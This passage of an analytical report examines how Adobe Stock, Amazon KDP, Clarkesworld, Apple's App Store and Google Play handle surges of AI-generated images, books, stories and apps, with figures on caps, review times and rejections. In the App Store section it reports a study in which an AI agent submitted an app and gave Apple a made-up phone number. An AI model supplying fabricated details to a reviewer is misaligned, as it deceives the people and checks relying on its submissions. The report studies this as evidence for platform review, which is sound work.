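Getty asks for evidence as well as promises. A contributor of vector illustrations wrote in January 2025 that Getty wanted to see the steps of their work for every illustration. Before 2022, it had asked only for realistic ones. Checking the steps is probably more reliable than a tick box, but honest illustrators do all the extra work. Documenting 20 drawings a week at ten minutes each takes more than three hours.

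Shutterstock banned generated uploads and later launched its own image generator. One reason to treat the two differently is that a company knows what its own generator was trained on, but can't easily check the rights behind a picture that a contributor made with someone else's tool. But the policy also lets Shutterstock sell generated images while contributors can't, so it protects Shutterstock's business at least as much as it protects photographers.

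### Adobe as shopkeeper and competitor

Adobe has a conflict of interest too. It decides which images to accept, how to rank them and whether to hide generated ones, and it also sells its own image generators, called Firefly. In April 2026 it added AI editing tools to the Adobe Stock site. Adobe pays contributors 33% of the price when a customer licenses a photo, but it may owe them nothing when the customer generates a picture instead. RedShark News' *Adobe Stock adds AI-powered features to boost content discovery and contributor earnings* reports that Adobe does pay contributors if their work served as a reference for the new image.

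Goldberg and Lam thought few customers were likely to start making their own pictures, since customers come to the site for reliable sourcing and clear rights. That may have been true in 2024, but Pieter12 reports in *Adobe's AI tool is destroying its own stock photo business* that an executive on Adobe's earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 said the traditional stock business had declined more steeply than expected. The sales growth measured in the study may therefore have been temporary.

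This doesn't prove that Adobe wrote its rules to favour Firefly. Accepting generated images makes sense for any shop whose customers buy them, and Adobe still needs photographers, whose work it uses to train its models. The conflict is clearer in the training terms, which don't let contributors opt out, so photographers can object only by ceasing to contribute.

On 17 September 2026, Adobe paid contributors its fourth annual Firefly bonus, based on the items it had considered for training over the previous year and how many licences those items had sold. Adobe sets the amount at its discretion, and its explanation gives no formula, so contributors can't check whether their share is right. It also lowered the minimum withdrawal for recipients from $25 to $1 for three months, which suggests that some of the bonuses were very small.

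Generated images also count towards the bonus that Adobe pays for training material, so a person who uploads thousands of Midjourney pictures can receive part of that money. The photographers whose work Midjourney was trained on get nothing from those uploads.

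## Amazon and Clarkesworld: limits on generated books and stories

Adobe's reviewers can judge a picture in a few seconds, but a novel takes hours to read. Amazon checks self-published books for rule-breaking and leaves buyers to judge their quality. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, considers every submission and rejects almost all of them. In response to generated text, Amazon limited how many books an account could publish in 2023. That same year, Clarkesworld stopped taking stories for a few weeks and then changed how it sorts them.

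### What authors have to declare

Since September 2023, Amazon has required anyone who publishes a book through KDP to declare text, images or translations that an AI tool created. A novelist who wrote every word but generated the cover must declare the cover, and one who had a model translate the book into German must declare the translation, even if a person carefully corrected it afterwards.

The rule followed months of talks with the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. The Guild had also asked Amazon to show the declarations on book listings, but Amazon didn't agree, according to the Guild's *Amazon's New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*. Publishers Weekly reported at the time that this might change. Two years later, Amazon still wasn't showing customers the declarations, according to The Decoder's *Amazon is still struggling to stem the flood of AI-generated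 fake books* (2025).

The wording of the rule hasn't changed either. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares the live page with 94 archived copies, the oldest from 20 September 2023. Entangled Text sells AI writing software and may want to reassure its customers, but anyone can check the archived pages. The company was responding to a newsletter's claim that Amazon had tightened its AI rules during 2026, and the only change it found was to the cap on new titles.

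Buyers never see the declarations, so an honest answer doesn't reduce an author's sales. But authors gain nothing by declaring, and some may worry about how Amazon will use the answers later. The romance writer Coral Hart told the *Guardian* that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, and she advises authors not to disclose their use of it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Amazon can remove a book that breaks its guidelines, but it first has to recognise undeclared AI text, which software does unreliably.

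Amazon can also close an author's whole account. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes authors who lose every book they have published and the royalties Amazon owed them, for reasons too vague to understand. Amazon closes accounts for many reasons, so these cases aren't evidence of mistakes in enforcing the AI rule. But a false accusation on KDP can harm an author far more than a wrong label on Deezer can harm a musician.

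### From three titles a day to two a week

Amazon limited new titles before AI-generated books arrived, but it did not disclose the number. In September 2023, it lowered the limit to three a day, as it confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023). It expected the change to affect very few publishers and let them ask for exceptions. The limit also covers journals and other books with little text, according to Holloway in *KDP AI Terms Places Limits on Titles*.

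Amazon's 2023 limit of three books a day allowed 1,095 a year, more than any novelist could write and more than most chatbot users would want to publish. Amazon has since lowered the limit twice. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reports that it fell to ten titles in 2025 and to two per format per week on 21 September 2026. An author can therefore release two new books a week, each as an e-book, a paperback and a hardback. Many articles still give the 2023 limit.

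The table compares the three limits with the roughly 300,000 e-books that appeared on Amazon each month in late 2025.

| Limit | New titles a year per account | Accounts that could supply 300,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three a day (2023) | 1,095 | 3,300 |
| Ten a week (2025) | 520 | 6,900 |
| Two a week per format (2026) | 104 | 34,600 |

The newest limit, two books a week, restrains the most extreme publishers. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week because that was the most Amazon allowed. At two a week, those books would have taken more than four years. Hart published 200 romances in one year, almost twice what one account can now release.

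Few people publish at that rate, though. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every e-book in eight smaller Amazon subcategories, from fantasy to sports biography. The tenth most prolific author there released about 20 books a year until 2022 and just over 100 in 2025. A limit of 104 books a year would barely affect even that author. Most of the increase must come from people who publish far less than the limit allows, and a cap low enough to affect them would also affect ordinary writers.

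The limit already affects some ordinary writers. For example, a novelist who gets back the rights to 40 old books now needs 20 weeks to put them all on sale. According to Holloway, Amazon's very short 2026 notice stated the limit, when the week restarts, that existing books aren't affected, and little else.

Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book store, restricts which books it accepts instead of how many each person may submit. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, has said it rejects 45% of the titles people try to upload. He argued that rejecting so many gives his staff more time for human authors. This screening does much more than a cap to keep generated books out, but nobody outside Kobo can tell how many human authors it turns away by mistake.

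### Releases doubled under the cap

When Amazon introduced the limit of three a day, it said it had "not seen a spike in our publishing numbers", Publishers Weekly reported. Outsiders' counts suggest that a rise had already begun. Monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to between 140,000 and 150,000 during 2023, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. They then doubled to about 300,000 by late 2025, with the cap in force throughout. The cap didn't prevent the increase, though the total might have been higher without it. There are no counts yet for the months since Amazon lowered the limit to two a week.

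Reimers and Waldfogel collected these numbers from Amazon's search page. A search for one month's books in one category shows the number of results, but Amazon rounds large numbers to the nearest thousand or ten thousand. So they split the seven largest categories into 148 subcategories and added up the results. They also took a random sample of about 333,000 books to represent the ten million e-books released from 2020 to 2025.

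The rise barely shows up outside Amazon. Americans registered about as many literary works for copyright in 2024 as in 2020. The number of ISBNs, the identifying codes that traditional publishers obtain for their books, fell between 2023 and 2024. The people producing most of these books evidently skip both steps and publish directly on Amazon.

### Whether the new books are any good

Reimers and Waldfogel had to adjust their main measure of quality, a book's number of ratings, because older books have had longer to collect them. They looked up each book twice, about a month apart, to learn how fast ratings grow at each age. They then projected every book forward to the age of five years:

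ratings at five years = ratings now × e^(sum of the monthly growth rates still to come)

To check that ratings are a reasonable stand-in for sales, they compared them with an outside firm's sales estimates. The correlation was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. The relationship they found was roughly

copies sold = 31 × ratings^0.667

so a book with 100 ratings has probably sold about 680 copies. The sales estimates end in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, so this check can't tell us whether ratings work equally well for generated books. Someone who publishes hundreds of them might buy a few ratings for each.

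By this measure, average quality began to fall after late 2022, most in the categories that grew fastest. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the 100 best new books in a category each month were no worse than before, and the next thousand had improved.

It makes sense that the improvement appeared below the very top. Suppose a category used to get 1,000 new books a month and now gets 3,000, but the average book is worse by 0.45 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely quality varies). If quality follows a bell curve, the book at each rank changes as follows, in standard deviations above the old average.

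| Rank | Quality with 1,000 books | Quality with 3,000 worse books |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Excellent books are so rare that tripling the number of new books improves the top-ranked ones only a little, and the fall in average quality cancels out that gain. The extra books make more difference further down the rankings. A reader who buys only the most popular new romance each month gains nothing from them, while one who has already read the top hundred has better books to choose from.

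Reimers and Waldfogel have become less optimistic about how much readers gain overall. In January they estimated that the growth in books could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. They later estimated a gain of seven percent for 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one covers a single year and only books with AI text, while the January one assumes that years of larger releases have accumulated. The newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), says only that the gain was modest. Its title also replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which better describes what ratings measure.

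The newest version attributes most of the gap between AI books and others to who publishes them. In the eight subcategories, 36 authors who first appeared in 2024 or 2025 already had at least 50 titles each. One had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 authors had no ratings on any of their titles.

Established authors now produce more books, but they still produce as many without AI as before, so their AI books are mostly additions. By contrast, the stock-image artists whom Goldberg and Lam studied supplied fewer non-generated pictures. Novelists may be more attached to doing the work themselves, or they may have had less time to switch.

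### Estimates that need more care

In *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that among the 14,419 novels Chakrabarty and colleagues tested, the number with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold in three years while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per title fell by more than half (8.9 ÷ 19.2 = 0.46). Rogelberg calls this a fall in revenue "per book sold", but it is per title and doesn't mean that copies got cheaper.

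The sample's design also explains part of the fall. The sample seems to contain only books released since 2023, so it started almost empty and would have grown many times over even if authors had kept publishing at a steady rate. By 2026 it also held many older books, and most books sell best when they are new. Comparing only launch-period revenue avoids this problem, and that revenue fell in seven of eight genres.

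Of the 2,880 novels with more than a quarter AI text, nearly 1,000 were over 90% AI text, so a ban on fully generated books, like Tidal's for music, would miss about two thirds of these novels. Some of them sell very well. Krass mentions one novel with substantial AI text that sold over 80,000 copies in a year and brought in $643,000.

Companies that sell detectors publish estimates too. Originality.AI flagged 63% of a group of more than 2,000 recent religious books on Amazon as likely AI-written, according to Rogelberg. Even if its detector caught every generated book but wrongly flagged 20% of human ones, a very high error rate, the true share would still be about 54%. How the company chose the books matters more, because a search that favours obscure new titles will find more generated ones. The company also has an obvious interest in a high number.

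Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies for children* looked directly at the listings. In one week it found 517 children's nonfiction books with signs of AI generation, such as glaring errors on the cover and authors with synthetic profile pictures. This count doesn't measure what share of children's books are generated, but a parent or an Amazon employee could verify each example.

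### Stolen names and unsafe guidebooks

In August 2023, the author and publishing consultant Jane Friedman wrote about books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written. Amazon at first refused to remove them because she had no trademark on her name, according to CoinGeek. After Amazon took them down, they were still listed on Goodreads, a book-review site Amazon owns. Goodreads suggested that she join a group of volunteer librarians and ask there for the books to be removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI*.

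Other authors have found quicker ways. The journalist Kara Swisher got imitation biographies of herself removed after writing to Amazon's chief executive, according to Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024), but most authors can't contact him directly.

Neither of Amazon's AI rules does much about this. A person who forges an author's name is unlikely to fill in the AI declaration truthfully, and a few fake books fit easily under any cap. A check on whether the person uploading a book is the author named on the cover would help Friedman, and it would not depend on how the book was written.

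The Decoder reported that AI-generated books on mushrooms confuse edible species with inedible ones. Such a book can do serious harm even if it sells only one copy, so the poor sales of most generated books do little to reduce the danger. Amazon bans content that is "typically disappointing to customers", which lets it remove a bad field guide once someone complains, but a beginner who buys a mushroom guide is least able to notice the mistakes. This is a good argument for showing buyers the declarations Amazon already has, at least for books about foraging or medicine.

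### Certificates of human authorship

Since Amazon doesn't label generated books, some writers label their own as human-written. In January 2025, the Authors Guild launched a certificate called Human Authored. An author registers a book, signs an agreement stating that a person wrote the text, and can then put the Guild's logo on the cover. Using AI to check spelling or grammar doesn't disqualify the book.

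The Guild relies on the author's word because it has no reliable way to test a manuscript. But lying takes more effort under this system than on KDP, where someone can leave a question unanswered. A false certificate requires a signed statement and the misuse of a trademark, which should deter a writer with a reputation to protect more than someone with 21 pen names.

Readers also learn little from the absence of a certificate. If humans wrote 50 of 100 new novels and ten of those 50 carried the logo, 40 of the other 90 would still be by humans. A reader who avoided every book without a logo would miss most of the human ones, including many by new writers who have never heard of the scheme.

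### Clarkesworld closes its doors

Clarkesworld requires everyone who submits a story to tick a statement that AI tools neither created it nor assisted with it, and the authors it publishes confirm this in their contracts. The rule is much stricter than Amazon's, since it also excludes stories that a person wrote and AI translated.

Clarkesworld usually gets about 1,100 stories a month, according to the Chicago Review of Books (2024). Before ChatGPT, its editor, Neil Clarke, dealt with a small number of plagiarised stories. Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) reported a reader's estimate, based on Clarke's chart, that the magazine received fewer than 20 spam stories a month until October 2022, about 50 in December, 115 in January and nearly 350 in the first half of February 2023.

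In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) wrote that 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans for spam. That is consistent with the figure of 350 stories, which would leave about 570 others, a normal number for half a month. On 20 February, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke closed the magazine to new stories. By then it had received about 700 human stories and 500 generated ones that month, according to Good e-Reader.

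Five hundred extra stories is tiny compared with what Deezer or Amazon receives, but at Clarkesworld someone has to look at each one. Many came from people who had read online that writing for magazines was an easy way to make money. Clarke thought these people were picking magazines that, like Clarkesworld, pay well and are always open to submissions.

Clarke disliked most of the obvious remedies. Charging a fee "sacrifices too many legit" authors, he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023). Commercial detectors made mistakes and cost more than a short-fiction magazine could afford, and one company that sold detection also offered a tool to help authors avoid it. Other editors might accept stories only from writers they knew, or block whole regions. Clarke worried that these measures would shut out new and international authors. Wildhouse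 Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes indefinite closures at some magazines and a shift towards writers whom editors already trusted.

### Two queues

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with a new first step. Clarke, who writes the magazine's submission software himself, added an automated check that sends each story to one of two queues. The magazine's first readers work through the main queue as before. Clarke alone reads the suspicious one, and there are three possible outcomes:

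- If he is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised, he bans the author.
- If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author, whose later submissions get extra scrutiny.
- If he thinks the software was wrong, he moves the story to the main queue and looks into whether the filter needs adjusting.

Clarke keeps most of what the software looks for secret and changes it regularly, as developers of email spam filters do. The check doesn't save time overall, but it keeps a sudden wave of generated stories from delaying everyone else's. He reports that Clarkesworld has since got through much worse waves than the one that made it close submissions. By May 2025 the magazine had banned thousands of people.

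Clarke has to spend his own time on the stories the software sends him. Thirty stories a day at five minutes each, for example, would add two and a half hours of work. He describes the actual burden only as "substantial".

A musician on Tidal loses a song if a detector wrongly flags it. Clarke said in 2025 that the worst result of a mistake at Clarkesworld was a longer wait, from a few hours to a couple of weeks. A delayed story doesn't lose its place, because the magazine has no monthly limit on acceptances. Clarkesworld has published some stories that the software had wrongly set aside.

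Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, writes that when he and his team are uncertain about a suspicious story, they are happy to reject it and move on. An author who didn't use AI then loses a chance at a sale and gets a flag that carries over to their next submission. The average loss is small, because only 1.21% of submissions reached the second round in 2025. But an author with an unusual style could be flagged repeatedly without learning why, and the magazine would have no way of finding out that it was wrong.

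### New and non-native writers

Clarkesworld's rule is a particular concern for writers who learned English as a second language. A writer who drafts a story in Portuguese and has a model translate it breaks the rule, even if every idea and character is their own. The magazine has tried to help such writers by accepting stories in other languages for short periods, but it has put those plans on hold because of the work of dealing with generated stories.

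Clarke also noticed regional patterns in the spam in 2023 but declined to publish them, partly because people could use them against honest authors from those regions. Clarke reports that the United States has since become the main source of generated submissions, so a magazine that had blocked the countries involved in 2023 would now be shutting out honest authors while missing the main source.

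International writers still submit to the magazine. In 2025 it received stories from 133 countries, and about 60% came from the United States, much the same as in the previous few years. Clarke doesn't break down acceptances or false alarms by country, so we can't tell whether writers abroad are treated equally once their stories arrive.

Clarkesworld received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. That is about 1,230 a month, roughly 130 more than in 2024. Suspicious stories that Clarke rejected without a ban also rose by roughly 130 a month, so the apparent growth was probably all AI-generated. As on Deezer, generated work seems to have added to a fairly steady supply of human work. Generated work is also getting harder to recognise, because more of it is now only partly generated.

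Amazon could adopt some of this. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 new e-books a month would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 160 full-time employees. If software picked out the most suspicious tenth, 16 people could review those books. Five minutes is enough to notice a garbled cover on a child's biography or question a stranger's use of Jane Friedman's name, though not to judge a novel. Amazon already employs human reviewers but doesn't publish how many books they look at.

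Amazon would have to be more careful than Clarke about acting on a suspicion that a text was AI-generated. A magazine can turn down any story it likes, and the author can send it to another magazine the next day. An author whom Amazon refuses has lost the biggest bookstore, so Amazon should investigate before rejecting a book, even when its suspicion would be enough to justify a rejection at Clarkesworld.

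## Apple's App Store and Google Play: reviewing every app before release

Amazon checks self-published books only lightly, but Apple and Google review every app before anyone can download it. The app stores are therefore a good test of whether review before publication can limit a surge in uploads. The number of new apps in Apple's store still doubled in the first half of 2026, and many of them have almost no users.

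### How app review works

An iPhone developer pays Apple $99 a year and uploads each app with a description, screenshots, a privacy policy and notes for the reviewer. Apple's software scans the app for malware. A person then checks it against Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which cover safety, performance, business, design and law. AI tools now help the reviewers, but a human still looks at every submission, according to AppleInsider.

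A reviewer who finds a problem rejects the app and cites the rule it breaks. The developer can reply, fix and resubmit the app, or appeal. Updates go through the same process, though Apple delays bug fixes only for legal or safety problems.

The guidelines don't require developers to declare AI-written code. Reviewers judge whether an app crashes, matches its description and is useful, so nobody loses an app because a detector mistook their code for a model's. Another basic flashlight app is likely to be rejected even if a programmer wrote every line.

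Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Almost two thirds of the rejected submissions broke performance rules, which cover crashes, unfinished features and misleading descriptions. A fifth broke design rules, which include bans on spam, copies and apps that do too little.

Apple rejects new apps far more often than updates. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that Apple rejected over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. About 600,000 new apps reached the store that year, so Apple rejected roughly two thirds of new-app submissions (1.2 million out of 1.8 million), compared with about 11% of updates. Each submission is counted separately, so a developer who needs five attempts to get one app approved adds four rejections.

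### What the surge consists of

Apple doesn't publish a count of new apps, so the usual figures are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. AppleInsider reports the estimates for early 2026, and TechSpot (2026) reports the half-year and historical estimates. The other figures in the table are derived from these estimates.

| Period | New apps in the App Store | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
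| 2016 (record) | 890,000 | |
| 2022 (low point) | 420,000 | |
| 2024 | About 460,000 (calculated) | |
| 2025 | Nearly 600,000 | +30% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | +84% |
| April to June 2026 | About 324,000 (calculated) | About +110% (calculated) |

Growth was therefore still speeding up in the spring. At the pace of the first half, when about 560,000 apps appeared, 2026 will easily pass the 2016 record. Some reports make the surge sound more sudden than it was. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple's App Store, and Apple is fighting back* describes the 84% as growth "in a single quarter", but that figure compares the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

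Most App Store submissions are not new apps, though people often treat them that way. Apple said in spring 2026 that it had processed more than 200,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*. Only about 18,000 new apps a week reached the store in the first quarter, equal to 9% of weekly submissions. If two thirds of new-app submissions still failed, new apps would have made up about a quarter of all submissions. The rest were mostly updates.

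The reviewers' total workload has grown much more slowly than the number of new apps. It averaged about 149,000 submissions a week in 2024, based on the total in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*, and 175,000 in 2025. But a new app probably takes longer to review than an update, and each new app that succeeds will add updates to review.

Downloads have grown much more slowly than the number of new apps. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose 2% in the first half of 2026, and TechSpot reports a 3% rise for 2025. Apple's own reports show a larger increase for 2025, from 839 million downloads a week to 930 million, or 11%.

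Download figures include old apps, so they don't show how new ones did. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the use of apps in their first three months on four marketplaces, by ratings or downloads. Total use of these new apps hadn't increased on any of the four. Huxiu's article on the same research, *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), reports that a growing share of new apps got fewer than ten ratings or fewer than 100 downloads.

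The paper suggests that the extra apps may be poor or that people may need more time to find the good ones, but its data can't distinguish between these explanations. A person will also use only so many habit trackers, so even a good new one may just take users from an older one.

### How strong the case against AI tools is

Nobody has counted AI-generated apps. The argument that AI coding tools caused the rise relies on its timing, how many developers use the tools, and measurements of what changes when developers adopt them.

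The timing is consistent with AI causing the increase. There were 46% fewer new apps in 2024 than in 2016, and the number then rose sharply as companies released agents that can write a whole program from a request. People call this "vibe coding" when the user describes the app and leaves the code to the model. Demirer and colleagues found simultaneous increases across several platforms, sharp in Apple's store and among extensions for Google's Chrome browser, and milder on Google Play. But they found little change on SourceForge, an older site for free software, so easier programming doesn't lead to more releases everywhere.

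Their best evidence comes from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before many people had such tools, and compared what the two did next. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, projects by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%.

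The gains shrink because people still have to check the code, decide what to build and get it released. If the 30% applied to apps, the number of new apps would have risen from 280,000 in early 2025 to 364,000 a year later, far short of the actual 560,000. Much of the remainder probably came from people publishing their first app, although newer tools may also have a larger effect than those in the study.

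The arrival of AI tools is the most obvious explanation for the jump in new apps after 2024, though the record in 2016 shows that a boom can happen without them. New apps had grown by only about 10% in the two years after the low point of 2022. At the 2024 rate, about 230,000 would have appeared in the first half of 2026, so AI may be responsible for as many as 330,000 of the 560,000 that did. This is an estimate of the extra apps, not the number generated by AI. Professional programmers use the same tools on apps they would have made anyway, so AI probably wrote some of the code in well over half of new apps. Nobody knows how many were made by a model from little more than a prompt.

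### How long developers wait

In March 2026, developers reported waiting seven to 30 days or more for Apple to review an app, which used to take one or two days, according to The Next Web. Most of that time passed before a reviewer opened the app. Apple denied that reviews were getting slower. It told reporters that reviews took 1.5 days on average and that it handled 90% of submissions within 48 hours.

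These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In a confirmation email quoted in the forum thread *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), Apple tells developers to expect a review within 24 hours for half of submissions and within 48 hours for over 90%. Suppose the fastest half take 12 hours on average and the next 40% take 36 hours. For the overall average to be 1.5 days, the slowest 10% must average about six and a half days. At 200,000 submissions a week, 20,000 of each week's submissions would take about a week to review, and Apple's figures would still be correct.

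Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?*, checked in October 2026, reports that tracked submissions spent an average of 6 to 15 hours in the queue during the year, plus an hour or two in review. But in *iOS app stuck in "Waiting for Review" for 11+ days*, two developers who had submitted apps in late July were still waiting in August. One of them had submitted a first app and couldn't open a business without it. In *App review expectations*, a relatively new developer reported waiting about five days on average.

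We can't tell from forum posts how common long waits are, but there are enough such posts that someone planning a launch can't rely much on Apple's averages. New developers may be overrepresented in the slow tenth, since Apple has no history to judge them by, although the email quoted above was about a routine update that had waited six days.

More apps don't have to mean longer review times. In 2016, a record year for apps, Apple cut its average review time from 8.8 days to under two, according to data quoted in MacStories' *Apple Shortening App Review Times*. Apple has far more money to hire reviewers than Clarkesworld or platforms that rely on volunteers.

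### Guideline 2.5.2 and apps that build apps

Apple has also been in a dispute with the makers of some AI coding tools over apps that can change after review. Many reports treat this as part of its response to the surge in submissions, but it is a separate problem. Guideline 2.5.2 forbids an app to download or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality" after review. Without such a rule, a developer could get a recipe app approved and then turn it into a casino.

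An app builder does something similar by design. A user asks for a habit tracker, a model writes the code, and the tracker runs on the phone without review. Apple makes an exception for apps that teach programming if users can see and edit all the code.

In March 2026, reports emerged that Apple was blocking updates to two such builders, Replit and Vibecode. It had been blocking updates to a third, Anything, since December, and removed the app from the App Store on 30 March. Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, had offered to show the generated apps in a web browser instead of running them inside Anything, but Apple rejected that version too. Apple said it was enforcing an existing rule and had nothing against vibe coding.

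The security argument is good when generated code runs inside an approved app, but weaker against Amin's compromise, because iPhone users can already open any web page without Apple reviewing it. The Next Web suggests another motive. Apple takes 15–30% of in-app purchases, and software that never passes through the store could avoid this commission. Apple's statements don't show which reason mattered more.

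The rule also affects smaller developers. In *Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2*, a developer describes an app whose users share forms for writing AI prompts. The reviewer concluded that users were installing apps made by other users. The developer says that the app downloads no code and that the word "install" may have caused the misunderstanding.

None of this reduces the number of apps in the review queue. Someone who builds a private tool inside Anything never submits it to Apple, so blocking Anything could even add to the queue. Apple added AI agents to Xcode, its own programming software, in February 2026. Apple cares about whether programs go through review, and those made with Xcode do, like any others.

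In October 2026, Apple added a rule against "bait-and-switch" apps. Like 2.5.2, it protects review from developers who show Apple one app and give users another. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) gives the rule's number as 2.5.19. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes it as part of a set of changes against harmful content and deceptive practices in app review.

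### Rules against copies, spam and trivial apps

The rules relevant to the surge of AI-generated apps are in the design section of Apple's guidelines. Apple rejects apps that copy others, that are little more than a repackaged website, or that repeat the same app under several names. A company that generates apps for customers may not submit them on the customers' behalf, which stops one service from submitting thousands. In November 2025, Apple also banned developers from using another developer's icon, brand or product name without permission (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*).

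Apple tightened its spam rule in June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) prints the old and new wording. Apple now refuses apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available". In crowded categories such as dating, wallpapers and simple timers, a new app must offer something meaningfully different. Apple may later remove the app if it isn't updated or doesn't "attract customers".

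The power to remove apps could matter a great deal, because Apple had rarely used the spam rule on apps already in the store. In 2025 it removed 418 apps for spam and 279 as copycats, out of more than two million. Apple removed 72,271 more in a clean-up of outdated apps. There are no figures yet on what has changed since June.

It is unclear whether reviewers will enforce the rule strictly. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a computer and the necessary accounts and told it to publish a simple iPhone app. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Humans stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it forgot where to find its login details.

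Apple approved the app ten days later. The app's sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. The agent had also given Apple a made-up phone number. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, and they advise app stores to prepare for agents that submit spam at scale.

One app can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that reviewers have little time for each submission. Apple testified in 2021 that it had about 500 reviewers. If it still has that many, each has around six minutes per submission, which is enough to catch an app that crashes but perhaps not to try every switch. Apple also rejected a slightly smaller share of submissions as the surge in submissions began, down from 25% in 2024 to 23% in 2025. AI tools may be helping developers avoid common mistakes, or reviewers may have become more lenient.

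An agent can also get around the ban on repeating an app by writing each version from scratch. Reviewers would then have to decide whether one breathing app is "meaningfully different" from 39 others. According to TechSpot, Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, has a more serious worry, that malware will get through while reviewers are overstretched.

### Google Play

Google also reviews apps before release but relies more on automated checks, according to LowCode Agency, a company that builds apps. Google publishes no target for review times and warns that some accounts may wait a week or more. One of the developers stuck in Apple's queue in July got the same app onto Google Play within a day.

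Google requires more of new developers before they submit an app. Anyone who has opened a personal account since November 2023 must test an app with 12 people for two weeks before publishing it. Google required 20 testers until late 2024. New developers must also prove their identity, and Google shows their legal name in the store. Businesses must provide a company registration number but don't need to find testers. The one-time fee is only $25.

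Google Play has also shrunk, from about 3.4 million apps at the start of 2024 to 1.8 million in April 2025, according to the analytics firm Appfigures. A likely cause is that Google tightened its quality rules in 2024 and began removing apps that did almost nothing, such as those containing a single wallpaper. The testing rule can't explain much of the drop, because it applies only to new apps.

Google's yearly security reports give the number of apps it blocked for breaking its rules and the number of developer accounts it banned.

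| Year | Apps blocked before release | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | More than 80,000 |

Google blocked 26% fewer apps in 2025, while Apple rejected 8% more. Google attributes its decline to defences that discourage offenders from trying. That is plausible, since someone who can't open an account can't submit an app. But the number would also fall if Google's filter missed more bad apps, and Google doesn't publish how many apps are submitted in total.

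The smaller rise in new apps on Google Play is also consistent with the entry requirements working, since developers for both stores have the same AI tools but only Google requires newcomers to find testers. Other differences between the stores could also explain it. iPhone owners spend more on apps, so a casual developer may choose Apple first. A better test would compare new personal accounts on Google Play with business accounts, which are exempt from the testing rule. If AI tools had increased new apps from businesses much more than those from individuals, the rule would probably be the reason.

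### What entry costs do to honest beginners

A fixed fee costs the most per app for a developer who has only one. Kapoor and colleagues spent $25 on AI use to build and submit their one app. The table adds the stores' first-year developer fees to that $25.

| Apps published | Cost per app, Apple | Cost per app, Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $124.00 | $50.00 |
| 10 | $34.90 | $27.50 |
| 100 | $25.99 | $25.25 |

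Either fee is trivial for someone who publishes a hundred generated apps, but $99 a year may be too much for a student in a poor country, especially if the app will never earn anything.

Google's testing rule has a similar weakness. A beginner must persuade 12 people with Android phones to stay in a test for two weeks, which is hard without many friends or an audience. A spammer can buy 12 old phones and reuse them. Developers also trade tests with strangers online, which satisfies the rule but reveals little about the app. The identity check is harder to get around in bulk, but it requires honest people to give up some privacy.

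Delays also hurt some developers more than others. A ten-day wait can ruin a small business's opening, while someone with a hundred apps in the queue can wait for the next approval. Apple's new power to remove unpopular apps from crowded categories could hurt the developer of a niche app, such as a timer valued by 40 people with a rare illness.

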